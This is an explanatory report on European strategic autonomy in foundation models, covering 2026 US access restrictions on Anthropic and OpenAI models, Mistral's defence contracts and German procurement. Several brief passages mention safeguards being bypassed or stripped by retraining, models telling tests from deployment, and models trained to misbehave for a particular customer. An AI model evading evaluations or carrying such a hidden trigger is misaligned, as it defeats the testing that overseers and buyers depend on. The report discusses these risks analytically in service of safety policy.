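# European strategic autonomy in foundation models and its effect on safety standards

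## What do strategic autonomy and safety standards mean for AI models?

In European politics, strategic autonomy is the ability of the European Union (EU) and its member states to act without depending on the consent of others, above all in security. The phrase comes from military planning. Since about 2020 the EU institutions have also used it for technology, and European governments now apply it to foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Examples include the GPT models of the American company OpenAI and the models of the French company Mistral. A government that asks for "sovereign AI" wants the owner, infrastructure and continued availability of such a model to be under domestic or European control, so that no foreign state or company can switch it off.

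Safety practice is what a developer or user does to find and reduce harm from a model, through testing, safeguards, security, monitoring and reporting. A safety standard is a written benchmark for that practice, and it can be a law, a code, a technical standard or an agreed test method. Sovereignty and safety are defined independently, so a ministry can require a European model without requiring any safety tests, or require strict tests for a model built anywhere. Whether the demand for domestic models improves safety practice or splits it into separate and weaker regimes is therefore an empirical question.

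### From French defence planning to technological sovereignty

France's 1994 defence white paper used "strategic autonomy" to mean a balance between defending national territory and sending forces abroad in support of international peace, according to *Strategic Autonomy*, a legal study in the journal European Papers. Four years later, at Saint-Malo, Britain and France called for the EU to develop a capacity for autonomous military action. Fiott (2018), in *Strategic autonomy*, recounts that the Clinton administration warned the EU not to separate itself from NATO, duplicate existing efforts or discriminate against non-EU members. According to Csernatoni (2021), in *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power*, autonomy typically meant only that the EU should be able to run modest crisis operations, especially in its own neighbourhood, without the United States or NATO.

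Finabel (2023), a body through which European armies cooperate, traces the first official EU use of "strategic autonomy" to a 2013 European Commission paper on the defence sector, which emphasised security of supply and access to critical technologies. The term became prominent three years later, when Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign-policy chief, wrote in the foreword to *A Global Strategy for the European Union's Foreign and Security Policy* (2016) that the strategy "nurtures the ambition of strategic autonomy". The strategy uses the phrase eight times without defining it, according to the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. That November, EU ministers defined it as the ability to "act autonomously when and where necessary and with partners when possible".

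That wording left room for different ambitions. Fiott treats autonomy as a spectrum and separates three versions: carrying more of NATO's burden, insuring against a gradual American withdrawal, and full emancipation, which would require Europe to produce and own everything it relies on. He also describes a dispute over weapons that now recurs over AI. Some governments care more about how well equipment performs than where it comes from, and like the closer ties with Washington that come with buying American. Others reply that Europe cannot be autonomous while the United States owns key technologies and has a say over how the buyer uses them. In 2018, 39.3 percent of the fighter aircraft in European air forces came from outside the EU, compared with 2.5 percent of the large warships.

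*EU strategic autonomy 2013-2023*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, says the focus shifted to economic dependence in 2020, when the pandemic exposed Europe's reliance on foreign supply chains. It finds the term in virtually every policy area from 2021. In February 2020 the Commission gave its first explicit definition of technological sovereignty. As quoted in Sarkar's *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026), the definition covered resilient data infrastructure, Europe's own key capacities, and its ability to "define its own rules and values". Rule-making was therefore part of sovereignty from the start.

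Sarkar also collected 22 cases in which European public bodies moved away from dominant software. The French Gendarmerie gave cost as its reason in 2005, while Denmark's digital ministry gave sovereignty and risk in 2025. Sarkar picked the cases by hand, so they show a change in stated reasons but not how common such moves are.

The current official definition, in the European Commission's June policy paper *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026), describes technological sovereignty as the ability to "develop, control and scale" critical technologies while reducing strategic dependencies and resisting foreign interference. The Commission says the EU relies on non-EU providers for over 80 percent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. It also says that sovereignty "does not mean isolation", and lists leadership in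 standard-setting among its aims. A footnote excludes initiatives on critical technologies for defence and space from the package. Although the concept started in defence, the EU's main sovereignty programme for AI and cloud computing is now largely civilian.

### Models, systems and open weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers make a foundation model. In pre-training, the developer feeds billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a neural network, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. The weights hold what the model has learned. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and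 with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

EU law calls such a model a "general-purpose AI model". The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable ones because of "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk specific to models that capable. People in the field use the term "frontier models" for those at or near the best capability available at the time.

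A model becomes a product as part of a larger system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. A contractor that connects a model to drone video and a map has also built a system. Filters that block harmful requests and answers are often part of the system, so a buyer who takes only the model may not get them.

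Most people use leading models through services that the developers run. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, usually without the training data or code, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. This appeals to a ministry because nobody can cut off its copy, sensitive data stays on its own machines, and its staff can retrain the model for their own language or task.

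Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall the copies or make users install a fix, and it has little means of seeing what they do with the model. Users can also remove the model's safeguards through further training. For these reasons, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern.

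However, a developer can deliver weights to one ministry under contract without publishing them. The ministry then has a copy that nobody can remotely disable, and criminals do not get one. Outside researchers do not get one either, so they cannot examine the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such examination among the benefits of open release.

### Four kinds of control

Sovereignty over AI is a matter of degree. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. To place a model in this range, it helps to ask who owns it, where it runs, who holds its weights, and who could train its successor.

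*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) points out that rights over weights, data and software determine who formally controls them, but the holder also needs electricity, networks and machines to run the system at scale. Ownership can also change, and Csernatoni (2025) warns in *The EU's AI Power Play* that Europe's most promising start-ups may move abroad or sell to foreign buyers.

A data centre's location determines which authorities can physically reach the machines, but it does not free the operator from foreign law. An American company's data centre in Frankfurt is subject to German law, and the company is still subject to American courts. This is the usual situation in the EU, where three American companies hold over 70 percent of the cloud market, according to the Commission.

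Holding a model's weights protects a user from being cut off and from less obvious changes to the service. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it routed requests that its safeguards had flagged, including some on biology and cybersecurity, to a less capable model. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on open and sovereign search agents, cites this as an example of the risk of depending on a provider. But the rerouting was a safety measure, and an organisation that runs its own copy of a model is no longer covered by the provider's safety measures. The paper also concedes that weights alone may not give enough control, since an organisation can find it hard to judge whether a model's behaviour fits its values, even on an isolated machine.

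The ability to train a successor matters because models age quickly. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an institution can achieve without starting from scratch. The information company Thomson Reuters took Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further for legal, tax and journalistic work. The final training run cost under $450,000 and the whole effort about $40 million. The new model averaged 78.5 percent across the paper's benchmarks, against 73.0 for the original and 79.5 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

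This gives the team a real kind of control at a fraction of the usual cost, but the team had no say over Alibaba's training data and still depends on outside suppliers for hardware. It also depends on someone else publishing a stronger starting model if it wants one next year. The safety results were mixed. The score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 97.3 percent, but robustness fell from 66.7 to 60.3 and the score on adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, fell from 95.9 to 93.4. Developers who retrain a foreign model therefore cannot assume that its earlier test results still apply.

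Common arrangements come out very differently on the four questions:

| Arrangement | European owner | Runs in Europe | User holds the weights | Successor possible in Europe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American model through its developer's online service | No | Depends on the contract | No | No |
| American model served from a data centre in Europe | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese open-weight model on a ministry's own servers | No | Yes | Yes | By further training |
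| European developer's model through its online service | Yes | Usually | No | Yes, mostly on imported chips |
| European developer's model on a ministry's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly on imported chips |

Vendors and governments can truthfully call any of the last four "sovereign." The table has no column for whether anyone has tested the model.

### Three layers of safety

People who argue about whether a model is safe are often talking about different things. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, hold that, with a few exceptions, nobody can settle safety questions by looking at the model alone, because so much depends on where and how people use it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, rejects this as a blanket claim and argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The reply seems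 right about the gravest risks, because a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen can bring that ability into every system built on it.

An army might use a foundation model to read drone footage and intelligence reports and to suggest targets. Safety questions about the model itself concern its dangerous capabilities and safeguards, such as whether it could help someone write malicious code or build a biological weapon, and how easily a user can remove its refusals. Evaluators can investigate these questions before the model's release, without knowing about the army. This is usually called pre-deployment evaluation.

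At the system level, the question is whether this product, with these cameras and this network, detects the vehicles that are present without reporting others, and whether an enemy can tamper with it. *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a UK defence ministry rulebook, describes dependability as how far a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context, including the mission, the human involvement and the environment. The ministry sets no scale for dependability, but requires confidence in proportion to how much users rely on the system.

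The operational layer covers who decides to fire, how much time they have, and which rules of engagement (the orders that say when troops may use force) apply. Having a human make the final decision does not by itself make up for a weak system, because people tend to trust automated output more than they should.

Good results at one layer do not guarantee good results at the next. A model with no dangerous knowledge can still mistake a bus for a troop carrier, and a highly accurate targeting system can be used to carry out an unlawful order.

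### The institutions and the yardstick

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, which excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises governments and EU institutions and drafts security certification schemes. The European Defence Agency helps EU governments develop military capabilities together and published the white paper *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* in 2025. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Department of Commerce, is the US government's civilian body for the same kind of testing. INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security, brings together the French state's evaluators.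 The EU, France, Britain and the United States belong to an International Network of ten jurisdictions that develops shared test methods.

Safety practice improves if more models face stricter tests and the results lead to action, such as a delayed release, a repaired safeguard or a refused contract. A new national institute that only repeats a developer's tests adds little, as does a strict test whose result changes nothing. Counting tests would also mislead because test results can be a poor guide to safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that results before release do not reliably predict risk in use, and that models now more often distinguish a test from real deployment.

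Safety practice fragments if tests diverge, if those who hold the results do not share them, or if some models escape testing. Some divergence is harmless, because an army has reason to run trials that a civilian regulator does not need. Fragmentation does harm when evaluators in Paris, London and Washington test the same model for the same thing, get different results and cannot compare their methods, or when each assumes that another has already run the test. Safety practice can also improve in one area while it fragments in another. For example, Europe could end up with the strictest tests in the world for commercial models and none for the retrained copies that its armies run on closed networks.

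## Why does Europe want AI models it controls?

No company that builds frontier models has its headquarters in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and Google's main AI laboratory, DeepMind, is in London, outside the EU. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Mistral, the best-known developer in the EU, trails these companies, and The Decoder points out that Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation it would need to catch up.

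Most organisations run AI on cloud services, which also come mostly from outside Europe. Three American companies hold over 70 percent of the EU market. Market share doesn't show how quickly customers could switch suppliers or what would happen if a supplier stopped serving them. For AI models, Europeans got a partial answer in the summer of 2026.

### The American access restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave it only to selected organisations. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with over forty members, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google. Techzine reports that members could use the model only for defence. Most of the early users were American, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, but Anthropic also let UK AISI test the model.

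No government had ordered this limit. It caused alarm in Europe because Mythos had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks, governments and infrastructure operators use every day, and no European institution could see the findings. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU states demanded access.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick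 signed the letter and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order followed a report that researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States as well as users abroad, though some press accounts mention only users abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that standard.

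The legal reasoning behind the order may matter to Europeans for longer than the order did. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two new steps in it. The Commerce Department treated access to a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. It also appears to have treated the model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to citizens of every country, including allies. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests its supporters thought the department lacked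 that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for the models. Only American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access at this stage, and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

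In the same week, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. The preview went to 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI had received a request, whereas Anthropic had received a legal order. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it had complied as a short-term step and did not want the process to become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from "global partners who need them".

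On 30 June Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored access the next day, after Fable 5 had been off for 19 days. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July after a review through CAISI (Stan, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, 2026). The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit (Ya Libnan, *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). It can also act alone. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the June order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

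The settlement increased safety testing for Americans. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research, but it made no matching promise to any European body.

### How Europe responded

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for technological sovereignty, responded on Sunday 14 June. He accepted that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns and called them a shared challenge, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission concluded that Europe needs more technological sovereignty, and added that its existing laws on AI and cybersecurity could help it manage such risks itself. The next day Henna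 Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

French officials went further. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, argued on RTL radio that the suspension would help Europe reduce its technological dependencies (RTL, *L'IA ce n'est pas le Far West*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council, the country's official advisory body on AI, saw a step towards the "practical normalisation" of cutting off foreign services (*Dependence Day?*, 2026). The calls for sovereignty crossed party lines, coming from Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, as well as Jordan Bardella and Geert Wilders of the French and Dutch far right (Shamir, *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026).

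The demand predated the June order. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the Commission had designed its sovereignty package mainly to reduce dependence on the United States, and the order reinforced an existing distrust. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, had been arguing for European control of AI for months. In April he told Politico that Europe needs to control AI, if only for defence (Haeck and Cerulus, 2026, *Europe needs to control AI for defense, top industry exec says*).

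Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch told a French commission of inquiry that the army should not let Anthropic's Mythos scan its code for flaws, because that would create a dependency almost impossible to reverse. He also claimed that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same vulnerabilities, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model. Both companies have a commercial interest in their claims, so a ministry would do better to test the models side by side on some of its less sensitive code than to believe either company.

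Mensch's commercial interest is considerable. Defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue, and the June order was very good publicity for the company. Whether the European option is also the good one, a question raised in The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*, depends on which risks worry the buyer.

### Four fears with different remedies

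In a message on Mistral AI's website, Mensch warns that relying on foreign technology leads to surveillance, economic decline, strategic weakness and the erosion of democratic freedoms. Reliance on foreign AI models raises four distinct fears: that a foreign state will cut off access, that it will read European data, that a foreign supplier will restrict how Europeans use the model, and that Europe will be left with worse models than everyone else.

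Europe's fear of losing access to models it doesn't control became concrete in June 2026. The harm varied with the user. Someone who wrote emails with Fable 5 could go back to an older Anthropic model the same evening, but a team using Mythos 5 to find security holes in a bank's software had no equivalent. A European-owned model running on European machines would largely escape an order of this kind. A ministry that holds the weights on its own hardware can also keep using the model if the supplier goes bankrupt or decides to stop supplying it.

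Whether an AI model counts as domestic depends on where the buyer is. A Polish ministry that uses Mistral's online service depends on a company under French jurisdiction. EU law limits what France could do to that service, but less so in defence, which member states still largely control.

Europe wants AI models it controls partly because whoever runs a model can usually see what users send to it. If the French army used an American service to check its code for weaknesses, the operator would hold both the code and a list of those weaknesses. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to bypass its safeguards, and it has promised to tell the US government about significant patterns of misuse. These are reasonable safety measures, but they also give a European defence ministry good reason to keep its data elsewhere.

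Buyers protect their data mainly by controlling the machines that run the model, and the developer's nationality matters much less. A ministry can run an American or Chinese open-weight model on an isolated network and send nothing abroad, while using a European online service still means sending data to a European company. A domestic developer does help with a rarer danger, that someone has trained the model to misbehave under certain conditions, for example by writing insecure code for a particular customer. Testers may not find such a flaw, so it matters whether the buyer trusts the developer.

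Foreign developers can limit how Europeans use their models. Glasswing members may use Mythos only for defence, and Anthropic has quarrelled even with the Pentagon over what the military may do with its models. A European army would have less bargaining power. Europe also has little say over how strict a foreign model's safeguards are. After the June order, Anthropic worked with the US government on a new filter for Fable 5. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, and it applies to European programmers as well as everyone else.

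Mensch offers defence customers a supplier that won't interfere with how they use its models. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in May, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). A domestic supplier with that policy removes the fear of being refused, and a ministry that holds the weights and the right to use them freely is protected even if the policy changes. But this also weakens safety, because a supplier that can refuse a use is one check on misuse, and without it the ministry has only its own rules to rely on.

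Some European AI executives worry that Europe will fall behind. Mensch has warned that it will get "leftovers" if it gives up on frontier AI, and the chief executive of DeepL, a German translation company, has said "We need our own models" (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). Security officials have a similar worry. According to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), Washington decides which NATO allies can use the models most capable in cyber operations, and an ally without them may learn of its own weaknesses only after an attacker does.

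A domestic model solves this problem only if it is about as good as the foreign ones. A weaker one could make things worse if a government requires its cyberdefenders to use it while attackers use something better. Supporters can reply that Europe will never train a frontier model unless it first funds weaker ones. That is a reason to invest in European developers, but it doesn't show that a power-grid operator should rely on their current models.

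### The case against building domestic models

Reiners (2026) calls the European fears overblown in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank. He describes the June order as a hasty reaction by officials whose only available tool was export controls. He argues that if the White House wanted to coerce its allies, it could do so without ordering America's most profitable companies to stop selling.

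He may well be right about the motive, but users lose the service whether the cut-off was clumsy or deliberate. An order that one department can issue on a Friday afternoon, without consulting the others, is also harder to plan for than deliberate pressure. In a letter of 18 June, Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) asked the Commerce Department what criteria it would use to restore access and who would decide. European ministries are unlikely to have known either, since a member of Congress had to ask.

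Reiners proposes that Washington guarantee its allies access to American models. This would cost Europe far less than building frontier models, and some of the European researchers whom The Decoder cites also favour contracts and trade policy over a race they think Europe cannot win. A contract with the developer would not have been enough in June, when Anthropic obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. The guarantee has to come from the US government, which has not yet given one. G7 leaders discussed access for "trusted partners" in June, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Later that month the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign, and his main request was guaranteed access to chips and models. Reiners reports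 that he came home without it. Even British officials, whose country's institute had tested Mythos from the start, were barred for a time from testing advanced American models, until the White House reversed the decision in October (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

Negotiated access may also come with conditions. In November the United States tried to widen Pax Silica into an economic security pact, and EU governments objected to vague definitions and to risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). If Europe had to soften its AI rules to secure American models, it would lose some of its say over safety without gaining a model it controls. Europe also has leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the world's most advanced chip factories need. According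 to IAPP, the Commission said in the spring that it would use the AI Office's enforcement powers to get access to Mythos if necessary.

Using several suppliers is cheaper still, and it protects against a single company's decisions. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release in September, but waited five months from Anthropic's first announcement for access to Mythos. A buyer with both suppliers would have had one model to use while waiting for the other. But two American suppliers give little protection against the US government, which in late June was restricting the newest models of OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time.

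Open-weight models are less vulnerable to a cutoff, since nobody can switch off a copy on the user's own servers. Reiners describes Chinese ones such as Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable in performance to American models and much cheaper to run. Adapting one is also affordable, as Thomson Reuters showed with Qwen. But the EU now officially treats China as a "systemic rival". An army has obvious reasons to distrust Chinese weights, and all users depend on Chinese companies continuing to publish them. Users who run a model themselves also have to do without a provider's safety measures.

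Europe would also train a domestic model mostly on American-designed chips, which both the Biden and Trump administrations have subjected to export controls, and Viola came back without a guarantee for those either. This weakens the claim that building a model ends the dependence, although losing chip supplies would do harm more slowly than losing an online model, which could be cut off within a day. If the United States stopped selling chips to Europe, the machines already installed would keep running, and Europe would fall behind over several years.

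Most offices and companies seem to need only the cheaper options, which are to use more than one supplier and to keep an open-weight model on European machines for emergencies. These options are least convincing for military software and for systems in which a hidden flaw could be catastrophic, because it matters who trained those models. Even there, buyers need only a model that they control and that is good enough for a particular job, which is a much smaller undertaking than matching OpenAI.

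## What are European governments buying and building?

European armed forces are buying foundation models, mainly from Mistral, and looking for European data platforms to replace those of the American company Palantir. A data platform collects information from sources such as drones, satellites and supply records, links entries about the same object, and displays the result on one screen. It can work without a foundation model, but many platforms now include one from another company so that officers can ask questions in ordinary language. A ministry could therefore drop an American platform and keep using an American model, or do the opposite, and news reports about "military AI" often don't make clear which a government has chosen.

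### The French contract with Mistral

France has gone furthest in buying models. On 16 December 2025, its armed forces ministry notified Mistral of a three-year framework agreement that lets military bodies use the company's models, software and services. AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, oversees it. According to *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon), the users include the armed forces, the ministry's departments and public bodies attached to it, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service. The Atomic Energy Commission designs France's nuclear warheads, so the agreement covers a body that does very sensitive work. The ministry has not disclosed the contract's value. A framework agreement mostly sets terms for later orders, so the list of users doesn't show how much any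 of them will use the models.

Mistral said its products would run on "France's own infrastructure". Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* mentions on-site servers and private clouds as options. On-site servers would give France about as much control as a user can have without training the model itself. The ministry also has a classified supercomputer for AI, called Asgard. Its defence AI strategy received €130 million in the 2024 budget, and that funding should double by the end of the current military spending law.

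Mistral will also fine-tune models on defence data, which means training them further on examples, perhaps intelligence reports paired with good summaries. The tuned model's weights may contain classified details that a cleverly worded question can extract, so the ministry has good reason to keep the model from outside evaluators. As with Thomson Reuters' retrained Qwen, earlier test results may not apply to the tuned model, so someone with clearance has to test it again.

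Army Recognition expects the first uses to be staff work: summarising orders and intelligence notes, translating technical manuals, searching maintenance records and turning scanned field reports into searchable text. It infers this from Mistral's product range, and the ministry may have other plans. These jobs carry less risk than choosing targets, though a summary that omits one line of an intelligence report can still mislead a commander. Army Recognition warns about invented facts, bias and contaminated data, and says the deal's value depends on whether AMIAD imposes strict security checks, model evaluation and human review. AMIAD would then be evaluating models it is also responsible for introducing across the forces.

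### Mistral, Helsing and models that steer machines

Mistral is also working on models that control machines. In February 2025, during the AI summit in Paris, it announced a partnership with Helsing, a Munich company that makes strike drones and military AI software, to develop vision-language-action models for defence. These models take camera images and an instruction in words, and output a movement.

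To build a model that controls a machine, developers often start with one that already handles images and text. Part of the network converts each camera frame into the numerical format the model uses for words, so it can process the picture and the instruction together. The developers then train the model on recordings that pair camera footage and instructions with the movements that followed. They can divide each control, such as the angle of a turn, into a few hundred steps and treat each step as an extra word in the model's vocabulary. The model predicts the next movement much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The machine carries out the movement, the camera supplies a new frame, and the cycle repeats, often several times a second.

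An ordinary autopilot follows a programmed route, but a drone with a vision-language-action model might respond to "follow the white van but stay behind the trees" even though nobody programmed that task. This makes the model harder to test, because users can give it far more instructions than testers can try. Chatbot safeguards also don't stop the model from misreading a scene, so testers need simulators and flight trials as well as lists of harmful questions.

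The partnership shows that Mistral's defence business, which has a policy of not interfering in how customers use its models, extends beyond office work. It began as a development project between two companies and is not evidence that any army has such a model in service.

### Germany's search for a supplier

Major General Jürgen Setzer, deputy head of the Bundeswehr's cyber command, told the newspaper Handelsblatt that the German armed forces would not adopt AI models developed in the United States, according to osna.fm's *Germany's Army Declines U.S. AI Models, Targets European Alternatives by 2029*. He said the Bundeswehr was evaluating models from German and other European manufacturers. This is an officer's account of the policy in an interview, and a minister could reverse the policy without changing any law. Setzer also said the Bundeswehr first had to build a platform to bring its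 data together, along with tools to analyse it, and that it aimed to be ready for combat by 2029.

In April 2026 the Bundeswehr ruled out Palantir for a planned military cloud and AI project, a decision about a data platform rather than a model. Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, who heads the cyber command, gave the reason that it was "unthinkable" at present to give industry personnel access to national German datasets (Großwald, *Bundeswehr Will Not Use Palantir for Military Cloud and AI Project*, 2026). Read literally, that would also rule out a German contractor's engineers, and it leaves open whether Daum would accept Palantir's software if only German soldiers ran it. The exclusion covers only this project, and police forces in three German states still use Palantir.

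The Bundeswehr is assessing 30 AI tools that process drone and satellite data to speed up battlefield decisions. The Next Web's *Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for its military* reports that most of the companies are German and that the French firm ChapsVision is one of the few foreign candidates. Daum expects a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full deployment in 2028. Some of the tools may contain foundation models, and others may be narrower software for recognising objects or drawing maps. Setzer's ban on American models would matter for the tools that contain foundation models, since a German company can build its product around an American or Chinese model.

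Testing 30 tools at once could improve safety. If the Bundeswehr runs them on the same footage and counts missed vehicles and false alarms as carefully as it measures speed, it will learn more than a ministry that buys from one supplier and accepts that supplier's figures. But the final system will combine several of the tools, and The Next Web expects integration to be the hard part. Tools that work well alone can fail together, for example if one reports uncertain sightings and the next treats them as confirmed. Testing the tools separately won't expose such failures, so the Bundeswehr will also have to test the combined system in the year or so between prototype and deployment.

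### The Franco-German backbone and NATO's Maven

In the summer of 2026 Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz agreed a joint declaration on defence, whose headline item was a European rival to Palantir. The two governments committed only to examine "a European sovereign digital backbone" for data security, AI and cloud computing, as quoted in The Next Web's *France and Germany pledge to build a European rival*. The starting point is Arcadia, a French command-and-control platform that commanders use to follow their forces and send orders, to be joined by unspecified "comparable German solutions". Arcadia uses AI, but the declaration is mainly about the platform and does not specify whose foundation models would run on it.

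The two countries' domestic intelligence services have moved faster than their armies. In June, France's DGSI announced that it would replace Palantir with ArgonOS, a data platform from ChapsVision, six months after renewing Palantir's contract. Germany's BfV also chose ChapsVision. Because ChapsVision is French, this gives France a domestic supplier but leaves Germany with a foreign one. German officials have since raised the concern that a French-led platform for the military project would create another dependency. If Germany builds its own instead, Europe may end up with two military platforms, each with separate trials and failure records.

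Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, argues that its software has been proven on every serious battlefield, and has compared Germany's refusal to consider it to a conversation about witchcraft. Berlin's objection holds even if the software works well, because an army that relies on it could be left exposed if relations with Washington break down. But Germany will have to wait for its alternative, which is at best a year or two away, while Palantir's Maven is already in service with the Pentagon and several NATO members.

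NATO uses Maven to process battlefield data, and a senior NATO commander told Politico that there was no real European alternative. Even if Germany keeps Maven out of its own headquarters, German officers in NATO commands will probably work with pictures of the battlefield that Maven has assembled, and German platforms will have to exchange data with it. An error in one system could then pass into the other. European governments with their own platforms would therefore still need to know how reliable the American one is.

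### EUROPA and the civilian projects

The EU's own effort to build a large model is civilian and open. In February 2026 the Commission opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to build a model with at least 400 billion parameters, or weights. The winner receives up to 2.5 percent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, for one year, according to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The Commission announced the winner on 19 June in *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), a week after Washington had cut off Anthropic's newest models. EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open-source model that covers all 24 official EU languages. Its partners include Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, according to Petryszyn's *Unia Europejska chce mieć swój ChatGPT* (2026).

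Heise's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two earlier large models from Domyn, Domyn-Large, with 263 billion parameters, and Colosseum-355B, so a step up to 400 billion is plausible. But size doesn't guarantee performance. Mistral has already built a model more than twice as large, and it is well behind the best. The Commission also wants the new model to outperform state-of-the-art systems, which is much harder than meeting its size requirement. Virkkunen said the project would show that Europe "can match the best", but at the time of the award EUROPA had only a plan and a year's computing time.

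The competition requires open weights and full alignment with the AI Act, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*, an announcement by the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca. The Act would apply to a model on the EU market anyway, so requiring alignment with it probably adds little. Releasing the weights openly brings the usual benefits and risks.
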